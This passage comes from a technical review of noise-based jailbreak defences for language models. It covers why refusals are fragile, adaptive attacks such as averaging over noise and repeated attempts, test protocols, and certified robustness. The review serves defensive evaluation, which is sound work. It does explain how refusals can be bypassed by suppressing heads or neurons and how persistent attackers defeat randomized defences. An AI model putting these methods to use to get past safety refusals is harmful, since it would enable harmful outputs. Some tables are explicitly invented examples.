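An experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that the effect of noise depends more on whether the model refuses without it than on the type of prompt. Harmful answers became much more common when they combined hidden-state noise with GCG. Without noise, those GCG prompts had succeeded only 14% to 37% of the time on the three chat models. The models still refused most of them, so noise could mainly turn refusals into answers, which may explain why the result looks like the opposite of RESTA's. Gu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if noise at any one layer worked, which inflates the increase.

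Results from middle layers complicate this explanation. Lin and colleagues found that noise there seldom restored refusals on jailbreak prompts. If narrow margins were the only cause, it should restore them about as readily as it removes refusals from plain prompts. Noise in deeper layers may push the model towards compliance on average, or jailbreak prompts may have a wider margin there. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found a related effect from steering models in a random direction. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27% in the first version of their paper, and to between 1% and 13% in a later one.

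The direction of a disturbance also matters when it is not random. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the loss of safety correlated with how much a steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction. Steering a Qwen 14B model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 4% to 42%, and adding simple attacks raised it to 80%. Disturbing a model under attack therefore does not generally restore refusals.

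Noise strength is harder to compare because the models have vectors of different sizes. RESTA's isotropic noise needed σ between 0.01 and 0.04 to stop GCG on Vicuna-13B, while Llama-3 received noise with σ between 0.005 and 0.0075 at each of its 32 layers. If the layers passed this noise on unchanged, its σ would reach between 0.028 and 0.042 by the last layer. That overlaps with RESTA's range, so strength is not an obvious explanation for the opposite results.

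Voting could restore some of the lost refusals, and the variation between Shahani and Scheutz's trials suggests how many. The rates are whole percentages, so there were probably 100 prompts. If each prompt had the same 32% chance of an unsafe answer in every trial, the rate would vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, whereas it would not vary if the same 32 prompts failed each time. Llama-3's rate varied by 4.6 points at the strongest noise, so its failures probably depended mostly on the random noise drawn in each trial. If so, a majority vote over 11 runs would cut the unsafe rate to roughly 10%. Gemma 2B's rate varied by only 2.8 points, which suggests that some prompts failed in nearly every trial, and voting cannot help with those.

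Narrowly held decisions are thus a plausible explanation for the effects of noise in the embeddings, but an incomplete one for the effects of noise in deeper layers. Nobody seems to have applied the same noise to plain harmful prompts and jailbreak prompts in the same model. Such a test should also record the gap between the logits for refusing and complying when no noise is added. If the explanation is right, noise should change the model's decision more often on prompts with smaller gaps, and about equally often on jailbreak and plain prompts with equal gaps.

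A GCG suffix is a very specific string, however, so noise might break its effect at a strength that still lets the model understand the harmful request. The model would then refuse as if the suffix were absent. Defenders have to measure whether such a range of strengths exists for each model, and how wide it is.

### Why refusals may be fragile

Refusals may be easy to lose because they depend on a small part of the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far each attention head's output pointed along the refusal direction. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads and had a classifier judge the answers to 50 plain harmful prompts. Removing a small share of the heads made harmful answers much more common in all four models. In one example, Llama-3 wrote a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its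 1,024 heads switched off.

The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas earlier work had found them mainly in early layers. Some ranked near the top for every prompt. The eight highest-ranked heads contributed less to refusal on jailbreak prompts than on the plain versions of the same requests, so jailbreaks seem to work partly by weakening these heads.

With more than 100 heads removed, Qwen increasingly replied that it was sorry but not sure what the user meant. It did so for 46% of prompts when 200 heads were removed. A search for the word "sorry" would count these replies as recovered refusals.

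Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that refusal is even more concentrated. In seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, suppressing any one of several neurons they identified was enough to bypass refusals across a variety of harmful requests.

The opening of the answer is another weak point. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model for harmless purposes can make it less likely to begin with a refusal and more likely to begin by complying. Such steering can also move the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, which leaves a smaller margin for refusal.

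These experiments show that refusals are vulnerable to targeted damage, and random noise doesn't target anything. A simple calculation shows when concentration would still matter. Suppose k heads contribute equally to a total push m towards refusal, and a disturbance changes each contribution independently, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction r of its size. The total then varies by

mr/√k

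With r = 1, this is half of m for four heads and a tenth of m for 100 heads. Spreading refusal over more heads would therefore help against independent changes, such as separate random masks for each head. It would help less against noise in a hidden state that all the heads take as input, because that noise affects them all at once.

### Training with attention-head dropout

Huang and colleagues trained models to spread refusals over more heads. They collected each model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless ones, then trained it to reproduce them. For the harmful instructions, they switched off each head with a probability of 50% and doubled the output of the rest, so that the model had to refuse without relying on any particular head. All heads stayed on for the harmless instructions. The training minimised

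0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless instructions)

The table gives percentages before and after this training. The first four rows show the share of harmful answers under attack. AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA are two versions of AutoDAN, SI-GCG is a variant of GCG, and the fourth attack uses random search. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen2-7B |
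|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 38 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.7 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| SI-GCG | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Random search | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 79.1 → 81.1 | 62.6 → 60.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 | 14.5 → 13.3 |
| MMLU accuracy | 46.4 → 45.6 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 69.9 → 70.0 |

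These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy, and the trained models refused about as many harmless prompts as before. Harmful answers also rose much more slowly when Huang and colleagues switched off the highest-ranked heads again. But they compared the trained models only with the originals. Ten passes over 256 refusals could strengthen a model even without dropout, so the same training with all heads active would be a valuable control.

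They did not test the models under random noise. Head dropout most resembles random masking drawn separately for each head, so it might protect refusals better against such masking than against Gaussian noise in every hidden state. Training on noisy hidden states, which Shahani and Scheutz suggest, would address Gaussian noise more directly.

### Testing three kinds of prompt

Before using noise as a defence, a defender should test it on plain harmful prompts, jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts, some of which should sound dangerous. The jailbreak prompts should include attacks that fail without noise as well as attacks that succeed, because noise could make the failed ones work. The model responds to each prompt with and without noise, using the same sampling settings, and a judge labels each response as a refusal, an answer or nonsense.

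The defender should then count changes for each prompt, as in this table of invented results for 300 prompts of each kind.

| | Refusal → answer | Answer → refusal | Answer → nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | 6 | 171 | 15 |
| Harmless | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A change in the overall rate can hide many individual changes. If 20 refusals became answers and 20 answers became refusals, the attack success rate would stay the same, although the noise had altered 40 decisions. Counting changes also gives a better estimate of uncertainty. With b changes in one direction and c in the other among n prompts, the net change is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

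√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the plain harmful prompts, the net rise in harmful answers is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3.

The defender should test each prompt with at least 20 draws of noise and report the chance of each change for that prompt, because a refusal that noise removes in one draw out of twenty will usually still appear in a single test. If the software samples tokens at random, the defender also needs pairs of answers without noise, to measure how often decisions change anyway. People should read as many of the changed answers as possible, because these answers decide the result and are few enough to check.

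### How fewer jailbreaks can mean more harm

The attack success rate on jailbreak prompts can fall sharply while the total number of harmful answers rises. Suppose a service receives 1,000 plain harmful prompts for every 50 jailbreak prompts. All the numbers below are invented, and the rates are the same as in the previous example.

| | Prompts | Harmful without noise | Harmful with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
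| Plain harmful | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 60 (6%) |
| Jailbreak | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
| Total | 1,050 | 50 | 70 |

A report that covered only jailbreak prompts would show a fall from 80% to 20%, yet the service would give 40% more harmful answers. Noise increases the total whenever

plain prompts / jailbreak prompts > fall in jailbreak rate / rise in plain rate

Here the right-hand side is 60/5, or 12, and there are 20 plain prompts for each jailbreak. If the rate on plain prompts rose by 30 points, as it did in Llama-3.1 at the strongest noise, two plain prompts per jailbreak would cancel the benefit. The defender therefore has to estimate the real mix of prompts and should consider how harmful the answers are, since a few detailed answers could do more harm than many vague ones.

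A defender can avoid most of this trade-off by keeping the refusals that the model gives without noise. The software first runs the model normally and returns any refusal. If the model answers instead, the software checks the prompt with noisy runs and returns the normal answer unless they lead to a refusal. Lin and colleagues' detector protects existing refusals in much the same way. In the invented example, this rule would leave about 18 harmful answers instead of 70, but it requires an extra run, and harmless prompts can now be refused in either the normal run or the noisy check.

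## Testing against attackers who know about the noise

Most tests of RESTA and similar defences replay stored attack prompts tuned on a model without noise. A prompt tuned on the noisy model might still work. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tuning an attack against a defence, using a perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded on 8.0% of prompts when it tuned its suffixes on the model alone, and on 88.0% when it tuned them on the model and filter together for the same number of steps. With more steps, tuning on both raised the success rate to 99.3%.

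Stored prompts are a fair test of a defence against people who copy a jailbreak from a forum. Testing it against more determined attackers requires an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Against a noise defence, this attacker knows everything except the random numbers that the defender will draw. The attacker can look for a prompt that works under most draws, or send one prompt repeatedly until a draw lets it succeed.

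### Optimising for the average

Looking for a prompt that works under most draws is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of scoring a candidate prompt x on one noisy run, the attacker uses the average over k runs:

(1/k) Σᵢ L(x, εᵢ)

The score L(x, ε) measures how close the model comes to complying with prompt x under noise ε. Averaging it over k runs divides its random error by √k, so 100 runs leave a tenth of the error. An attacker who uses gradients can average them in the same way. Averaging makes the search take k times as much computation, so it is slower but still possible.

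In the earlier margin model, a noisy run complies with probability Φ((m − mu)/s). An attack on the clean model raises only m, the lead for complying without noise, and may produce a prompt for which mu, the noise's average push towards refusal, is also large. With m = 4, mu = 5 and s = 2, the prompt always works on the clean model but only 31% of the time on the noisy one. EOT in effect raises m − mu. A prompt with m = 3 and mu = 1 scores higher under EOT, because it works 84% of the time with the same noise. A defence can withstand EOT only if such prompts are absent or very hard to find.

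### Stochastic activation pruning and its defeat

Defenders of image classifiers went through this cycle several years earlier. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two early methods that put randomness inside the network. One adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer, and the other, defensive dropout, switches off units with equal probability. Both also apply the randomness during training.

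Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method that works on a finished network. In each layer, the software draws r activations at random, with replacement, and sets all those it never drew to zero. According to the formulas in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the chance of picking activation hⱼ in one draw is

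pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

so it survives with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The software divides each survivor by this probability to keep the layer's average output unchanged, much like the correction for randomly masked cache entries. With 100 draws, an activation that makes up 1% of the layer's total survives 63% of the time and grows by a factor of 1.6. One that makes up 0.1% survives 10% of the time and grows more than tenfold.

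Dhillon and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a player in a zero-sum game often does best by choosing moves at random. But an opponent who knows the probabilities, though not the next move, can still choose the best reply to those probabilities, and EOT searches for that reply.

The original tests used an attack that took a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and added up the gradients from ten draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 9% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so luck does not explain the result.

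A second defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers had tested an attack on a small set of fixed patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, again under the ten-out-of-ten rule. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, seven of which relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

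They also listed five signs of this problem, such as random guessing finding attacks that gradient-based methods miss. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case, and that defences with noise inside the network often appear robust because their gradients are useless to an attacker.

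Stochastic activation pruning is similar to adding noise to hidden states, so its defeat suggests that such noise may fail too. However, the attack on it was easier than an attack on a chat model, because pixels can be changed by tiny amounts in the direction of an averaged gradient, while a prompt can be changed only by whole tokens.

### Trying again

An attacker who sends the same prompt repeatedly needs no gradients and no skill. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

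1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 2%, this gives 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on an image classifier that labels each picture by a vote over noisy copies. The share of pictures labelled correctly on every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote. When they used the same noise for every attempt, the share stayed constant.

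An average success rate of 2% does not determine what happens after 100 attempts, because prompts may differ in how often they succeed. The table shows the share of prompts that succeed at least once in four cases with the same average.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half work 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
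| A tenth work 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 2% always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

Repeated attempts also weaken the rule that rejects a prompt if any noisy run refuses. In the margin model with m = 1, s = 2 and mu = 0, the rule with 11 runs fails to reject the jailbreak prompt 1.7% of the time, so an attacker who submits it 100 times has an 82% chance of getting it through at least once. Using 22 runs would cut that chance to about 3%, but the rule would reject 13% of the harmless prompts with a lead of 5, up from 7%.

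Plain harmful prompts need the same check. In Shahani and Scheutz's tests, the weakest noise raised Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers only from 1% to 1.8%. If the extra 0.8 points were spread evenly over the prompts, someone who sent the same plain harmful prompt 100 times would have a 55% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Their published averages do not show how the increase was spread.

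### Fixed noise and limits on attempts

A defender can make it pointless to repeat a prompt exactly by computing the noise from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always receives the same noise. However, an attacker can still get new noise by adding a comma to the prompt. Using one noise pattern for all prompts avoids this, since nearly identical prompts then receive nearly the same disturbance and will often get the same result. But attackers can gradually learn to work around a permanent pattern.

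Lucas and colleagues measured how much protection a classifier loses when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. The vote over noisy copies lost almost none once it included about five copies. They concluded that the protection came from combining several nearby copies, not from unpredictability. For DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model, accuracy under attack fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three worked as well as fresh noise. These results come from small images and one type of gradient attack, so the number of patterns a chat model would need is unknown. Fixing the noise also removes the certified guarantees of randomized smoothing.

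Limits on attempts address repetition more directly. If a service closes an account after five refusals, a prompt with a 2% chance per attempt succeeds on about 10% of accounts. An attacker would need seven accounts for an even chance, and the service could make that harder by recognising similar requests from different accounts. These limits do little against an attacker who has the same open model, who can run the defence privately, test prompts under thousands of noise draws and send only one that nearly always works.

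Attempts may also depend on each other in ways the defender did not intend. If software stores noisy cache blocks and reuses them, a repeated prompt is processed with the same noise. Earlier refusals that stay in the conversation may also make the next refusal more likely. A test's estimate for 100 attempts applies to the real service only if the test reproduces these conditions.

### Adaptive tests on language models

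Lin and colleagues reran two attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, directly against defended models. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the ordinary attack and then the adaptive one. RESTA and the detector both add noise to embeddings.

| | No defence | RESTA | Lin and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 69 | 30 → 36 | 0 → 2 |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 | 44 → 48 | 26 → 33 |
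| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 0 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31 | 20 → 25 | 10 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 31 | 22 → 24 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60 | 49 → 46 | 29 → 30 |

Adapting the attacks to the defence seems to have helped them only a little. But a difference between two rates near 33%, each from 100 prompts, has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so chance could explain every change in the table. The rise from 30% to 36% is also less reliable because the 30% may come from Hase and colleagues' prompts. On Qwen2.5, the adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo did slightly worse against RESTA than the ordinary version. An informed attacker could always use the ordinary attack instead, so a real drop in success would mean the adaptation was poor.

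These attacks were also adaptive in a narrow sense, since Lin and colleagues describe running them against the defended model and using its replies to guide them. They report no averaging over noise, no adapted version of GCG or random search, and no success rates for repeated attempts. The missing success rates matter for both defences, because RESTA draws new noise for each request and most of the detector's search is random.

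In *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) made one of the few attempts at EOT on a language model. Their defence perturbs the prompt's text by deleting 30% of its tokens at random. It repeats this 20 times and rejects the prompt if more than a fifth of the shortened versions lead to a refusal. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B with a new random deletion at each step, and the attack made no lasting progress.

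That is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because each step used only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues needed ten to get useful gradients against activation pruning. GCG also keeps the suffix with the best score so far, and when scores are noisy this favours suffixes that scored well because of a lucky deletion. Cao and colleagues mention this problem and the difficulty of finding a prompt that works both with and without deletions.

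### High robustness or weak attacks

Chen and colleagues applied their strong white-box attack to seven defences on three models, using 50 harmful requests and a suffix of up to 20 tokens. The deterministic defences were a perplexity filter and three methods that add safety text to the prompt. The table gives the refusal rate, measured as the percentage of answers that contained a refusal phrase.

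| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic defences | 0 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Random token replacement | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random token masking | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| SmoothLLM | 62 | 68 | 64 |

An attack can only show that a defence is no more robust than the measured rate. For the deterministic defences that rate is close to zero, so their true robustness must be too. For random token masking on Vicuna, the true robustness could be anywhere between a certified lower bound and the measured 86%.

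The random defences may really be much stronger. A tuned suffix depends on particular tokens, and random masking removes some of them in every draw. Perhaps few 20-token suffixes can still work after that, and an attacker with more computation would hardly do better.

Chen and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the randomness disrupted the attack. The attack improves a suffix by trying changes and comparing scores, so noise can make it choose the wrong changes, an effect that Qin and colleagues analysed for images. The parts of the attack that Chen and colleagues list and test do not include averaging each score over many draws. In their results for the perplexity filter, a small mismatch between the tokens used in tuning and those used in the final test cut the attack's success from 88.0% to 9.3%, which would have made a broken defence look 91% robust.

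They add that successful suffixes should exist, since 20 tokens are enough to ask the model to refuse and explain the danger, which could make a harmful request look safe to a detector. This argument is less convincing because, even if such a suffix got past the detector, the model would refuse instead of giving the harmful answer the attacker wants.

The results fit both readings. Repeating the attack with 1, 10 and 100 draws per score would help tell them apart. If measured robustness fell steadily as the draws increased, that would mean the original attack was too weak, but if it levelled off well above zero, the case for real robustness would be stronger, at least against suffixes. Neither outcome would apply directly to noise in embeddings, hidden states or caches, because all three random defences change tokens or characters.

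### Averaging against classifier defences in 2026

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that averaging is particularly useful against random defences. It compares three defences of an image classifier, ViT-B/16, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, against an attacker who sees only the classifier's scores. Random logit scaling (RLS) multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10 at each query. The other two defences, AAA and the paper's own GCD, alter the scores in a fixed way to send the attacker's search in a wrong direction.

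The tests used two adaptive versions of the Square attack. One averages ten outputs for each score, and the other, Pendulum, reverses its direction when progress stalls. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS (random) | 36.19 | 23.55 | 36.19 |
| AAA (deterministic) | 21.94 | 40.53 | 40.53 |
| GCD (deterministic) | 24.04 | 30.12 | 30.12 |

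Averaging was the better attack only against the random defence, as expected, since a deterministic defence returns the same output all ten times and the attacker learns nothing from the repeats. Averaging ten outputs still leaves about a third of the random error, so averaging more might have raised the 36.19% further.

AAA, a deterministic defence, did worst when each defence was tested against the attack suited to breaking it, so the table does not show that deterministic defences are generally safer. A test that used only averaging would have ranked AAA first. The study lists Nguyen and colleagues' hidden-layer noise among its baselines but reports no results for it. Attackers get less information from a chat service that returns only text than from these scores, so attacks on such a service may need many more queries.

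### A test protocol

A defender can test a noise defence against informed attackers in six steps:

1. Fix the place, strength and decision rule of the noise before designing any attack.
2. Prepare five versions of the model: no noise with the highest-scoring token always chosen, no noise at the service's normal temperature, no noise at a higher temperature, fresh noise, and one fixed noise pattern.
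3. Run at least one attack that learns from the defended model's replies and one that averages over the noise. Increase the number of draws per score from 1 to 10 to 100, or until success stops rising.
4. Send each finished prompt 100 times to every version, with noise that the attack has not seen. Include stored jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts.
5. Report the share of prompts that succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, counting the best attack for each prompt.
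6. Give a 95% interval for each share, treating the prompt and not the single attempt as the unit.

If the defence votes over 11 noisy runs, one attempt means one complete vote, so 100 attempts take 1,100 runs.

The versions without noise are necessary because ordinary sampling also gives attackers a new chance with each attempt. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 2% of the time at its normal temperature, attackers can already succeed by repeating the prompt, and the defender needs to know whether noise makes this easier or harder. The higher temperature should be the one at which answers to harmless prompts vary as much as they do with noise. Lucas and colleagues recommend the version with fixed noise, which shows how much of the protection depends on unpredictability.

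The attacks need checking too. With the noise strength set to zero, an adaptive attack should succeed about as often as the ordinary attack does on the undefended model. If it doesn't, its failure against the noise is little evidence that the defence works.

The judge's errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful answers, a model that always refuses will still seem to give a harmful answer at least once in 100 attempts on 63% of prompts. Human reviewers should therefore read the answers labelled harmful for each prompt until they confirm that one is harmful or have read them all.

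The intervals are often wider than defenders expect. If 30 of 100 prompts succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. As in the earlier calculation for damaged answers, 60 independent attempts that all fail are still consistent with a true success rate of about 5%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts on one prompt have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, a defender would need about 2,840 attempts that all fail.

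## What can be proved

A certificate is a proof that no change to a prompt within a stated set can alter the system's decision. It holds whatever method the attacker uses, whereas a test covers only the attacks tried. Randomized smoothing, which decides by vote over many noisy copies of an input, can provide such proofs. Hase and colleagues report measurements of RESTA but no certificate. A certificate's value depends on whether real jailbreak prompts fall inside the set it covers.

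### The guarantee for one decision

Take a decision with two outcomes, refusing or complying, and let x be all of the prompt's embeddings joined into one long vector. Suppose the model refuses with probability p, above one half, when the software adds independent Gaussian noise of strength σ to every number in x. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that refusal stays the more common outcome for every vector closer to x than

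R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal number falls below 1.28 in 90% of draws.

The proof considers the worst model that fits the known value of p. If the attacker shifts x by a distance d in some direction, the worst model refuses on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction and complies on the other side. To refuse with probability p, it must have this boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so the attacker has to move that far to bring refusals down to half. Every other model with the same p resists at least as long. After a shift of d, the probability of refusal is at least

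Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

and p alone cannot support a stronger claim.

Stronger noise does not always give a larger radius, because it usually lowers p. If the lead for refusing is a linear function w·x + b, the radius equals the lead divided by |w| at every noise strength. This is the distance from x to the nearest point where the model stops refusing, so in this case smoothing proves robustness that the model already had.

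A certificate also shows that a decision is stable, but not that it is right. If most noisy runs answer a jailbreak prompt, the same formula proves that they will answer its close neighbours too. A defender therefore has to start from a plain harmful prompt that the model refuses and check whether the jailbreak version lies within R of it.

### Estimating p from samples

The defender cannot average over every possible noise vector, so they run the model n times with random noise and count the refusals. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound on the probability of refusal, with 99% confidence. The bound is the probability of refusal at which at least that many refusals would occur 1% of the time. If the model refuses in all n runs, the bound is 0.01^(1/n).

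| Runs, all refusing | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.33σ |
| 100 | 0.955 | 1.70σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 3.31σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999995 | 4.43σ |

If only 90 of 100 runs refuse, the bound on p is about 0.81 and the radius about 0.87σ.

Suppose a defender knows that p is exactly 0.9 and uses σ = 1, so the radius is 1.28. An attacker replaces 20 tokens, and each replacement moves an embedding by 1. The total shift is √20, or 4.47, far outside the radius. The attack may still fail, but the proof guarantees a refusal in only 0.07% or more of noisy runs. The guarantee covers replacing one token but not two, which would give a shift of 1.41. Even if the model refused in all of a million noisy runs, the radius would be 4.43, still slightly less than the attack's shift.

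The strongest isotropic noise that Hase and colleagues needed against GCG had σ = 0.04. At p = 0.9, this noise level certifies shifts of up to 0.05, although the noise vector on each token is typically 2.9 long. The certified shift is so much smaller because it depends only on the noise along the attacker's chosen direction.

Smoothing in embedding space suits some older attacks better than it suits jailbreaks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, used it against attacks that replace words with synonyms, whose embeddings tend to lie close together. Jailbreak prompts aren't limited to synonyms. They also tend to be longer than the original request, and the distance between prompts of different lengths is undefined unless the defender pads the shorter one with dummy tokens.

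### Noise in deeper layers and caches

If the noise enters after layer 10, the formula still holds, but x now stands for the hidden states after that layer. The attacker chooses tokens, and the first ten layers turn the resulting change in the embeddings into a change in the hidden states. To certify a radius for the embeddings, the defender therefore needs a number L such that these layers never lengthen a shift by more than a factor of L. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p)/L. If each of the ten layers could double a shift, L would be 1,024, and a radius of 1.28 after layer 10 would cover only embedding shifts below 0.00125.

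The noise also has to cover every route from the prompt to the decision. If the software adds noise only to the last token's hidden state, later layers can still use the other tokens' clean states. Adding noise to all of the prompt's hidden states after layer 20 covers the first token of the answer but not the later ones, because the model can also use the earlier layers' clean cache entries when it generates those.

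Noise added to the cache after prefill does not affect the first output token. A certificate for the remaining output tokens would cover only shifts in the cached entries, and changing one early prompt token alters the entries of all later tokens in every layer above the first.

### From one decision to a whole answer

A 300-token answer is a sequence of 300 decisions, each with more than two options. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues reduce these to one decision by having an oracle, such as a classifier, label the complete answer as harmful or harmless. The certificate then covers the oracle's label, which may be wrong.

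The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over noisy runs. If it ensures only that just over half of the runs are harmless, a service that returns the answer from a single run may still give harmful help almost half of the time.

Chen and colleagues describe a narrower option, which is to certify that the answer does not begin with "Sure". This covers only attacks that aim for that word. Certifying every token of a 300-token answer separately would be much harder. The whole answer would be guaranteed not to change only within the smallest of the 300 radii. With 99% confidence in each certificate, three of the 300 would be false on average if each had the full 1% chance of error.

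### Counting changed tokens

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of long answers by certifying a safety detector, a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or harmless. They add noise to the text, not to embeddings, hidden states or caches, by either masking each token with probability β or replacing it with a random token with the same probability.

Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, masking hides all of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen from the original prompt. If the detector flags noisy copies of the original with probability p, it flags copies of the changed prompt with a probability of at least

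p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and one changed token, this bound is 0.1 even when p is 1, so a majority vote could never produce a certificate. Chen and colleagues instead count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. They calibrated this threshold on harmless prompts and warn that doing so does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50% in six representative cases, the average certified radius fell to zero.

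The next table gives the average number of changed tokens certified for 50 harmful requests, with β = 0.1 and a million noisy copies of each request.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii are small partly because the requests are short. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing about three well-chosen tokens would remove the harmful meaning. A correct detector should then stop flagging the prompt.

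The test for suffix attacks left the first ten tokens of the request clean, added padding at the end and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The average radius for Llama-3 rose to 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with replacement. These figures are close to the maximum that the formula allows. With a million copies and this threshold, masking can certify at most seven changed tokens for any prompt at β = 0.25, and at most four at β = 0.1.

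Their own attack used suffixes of 20 tokens, a length at which the proved lower bound is zero, although the models still refused 80% to 88% of the prompts. The measurement concerned complete answers and the certificate concerns a detector, so the two figures bracket the true robustness only loosely. The average radius for masking was 12.35 at β = 0.5. It is infinite at β = 1, because the detector receives only the first ten tokens.

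Such a detector would take a great deal of computation. A defender would need about 65,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flagged copy of a prompt exactly at the threshold.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply random masking inside the model. For each copy of the prompt, Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS) keeps k of the N tokens in the user's message and blocks attention to the rest. The system prompt and chat template stay visible. CSS then decides whether to refuse by a vote across the copies. Because models handle such gaps badly, Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on randomly masked prompts with the correct safety labels, a step they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

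CSS comes closer than any other method here to hiding random cache entries from every attention head. But CSS hides the tokens from the start of prefill, so they cannot influence the decision, and the proof relies on this. Masking the cache after prefill would be too late, because the remaining entries would already contain information from the hidden tokens.

Two prompts that differ in r tokens look the same to the model whenever CSS keeps none of those tokens. The probability of this is

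ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For long prompts, ρ is roughly (1 − k/N)ʳ. The theorem states that changing r tokens cannot reverse the vote if

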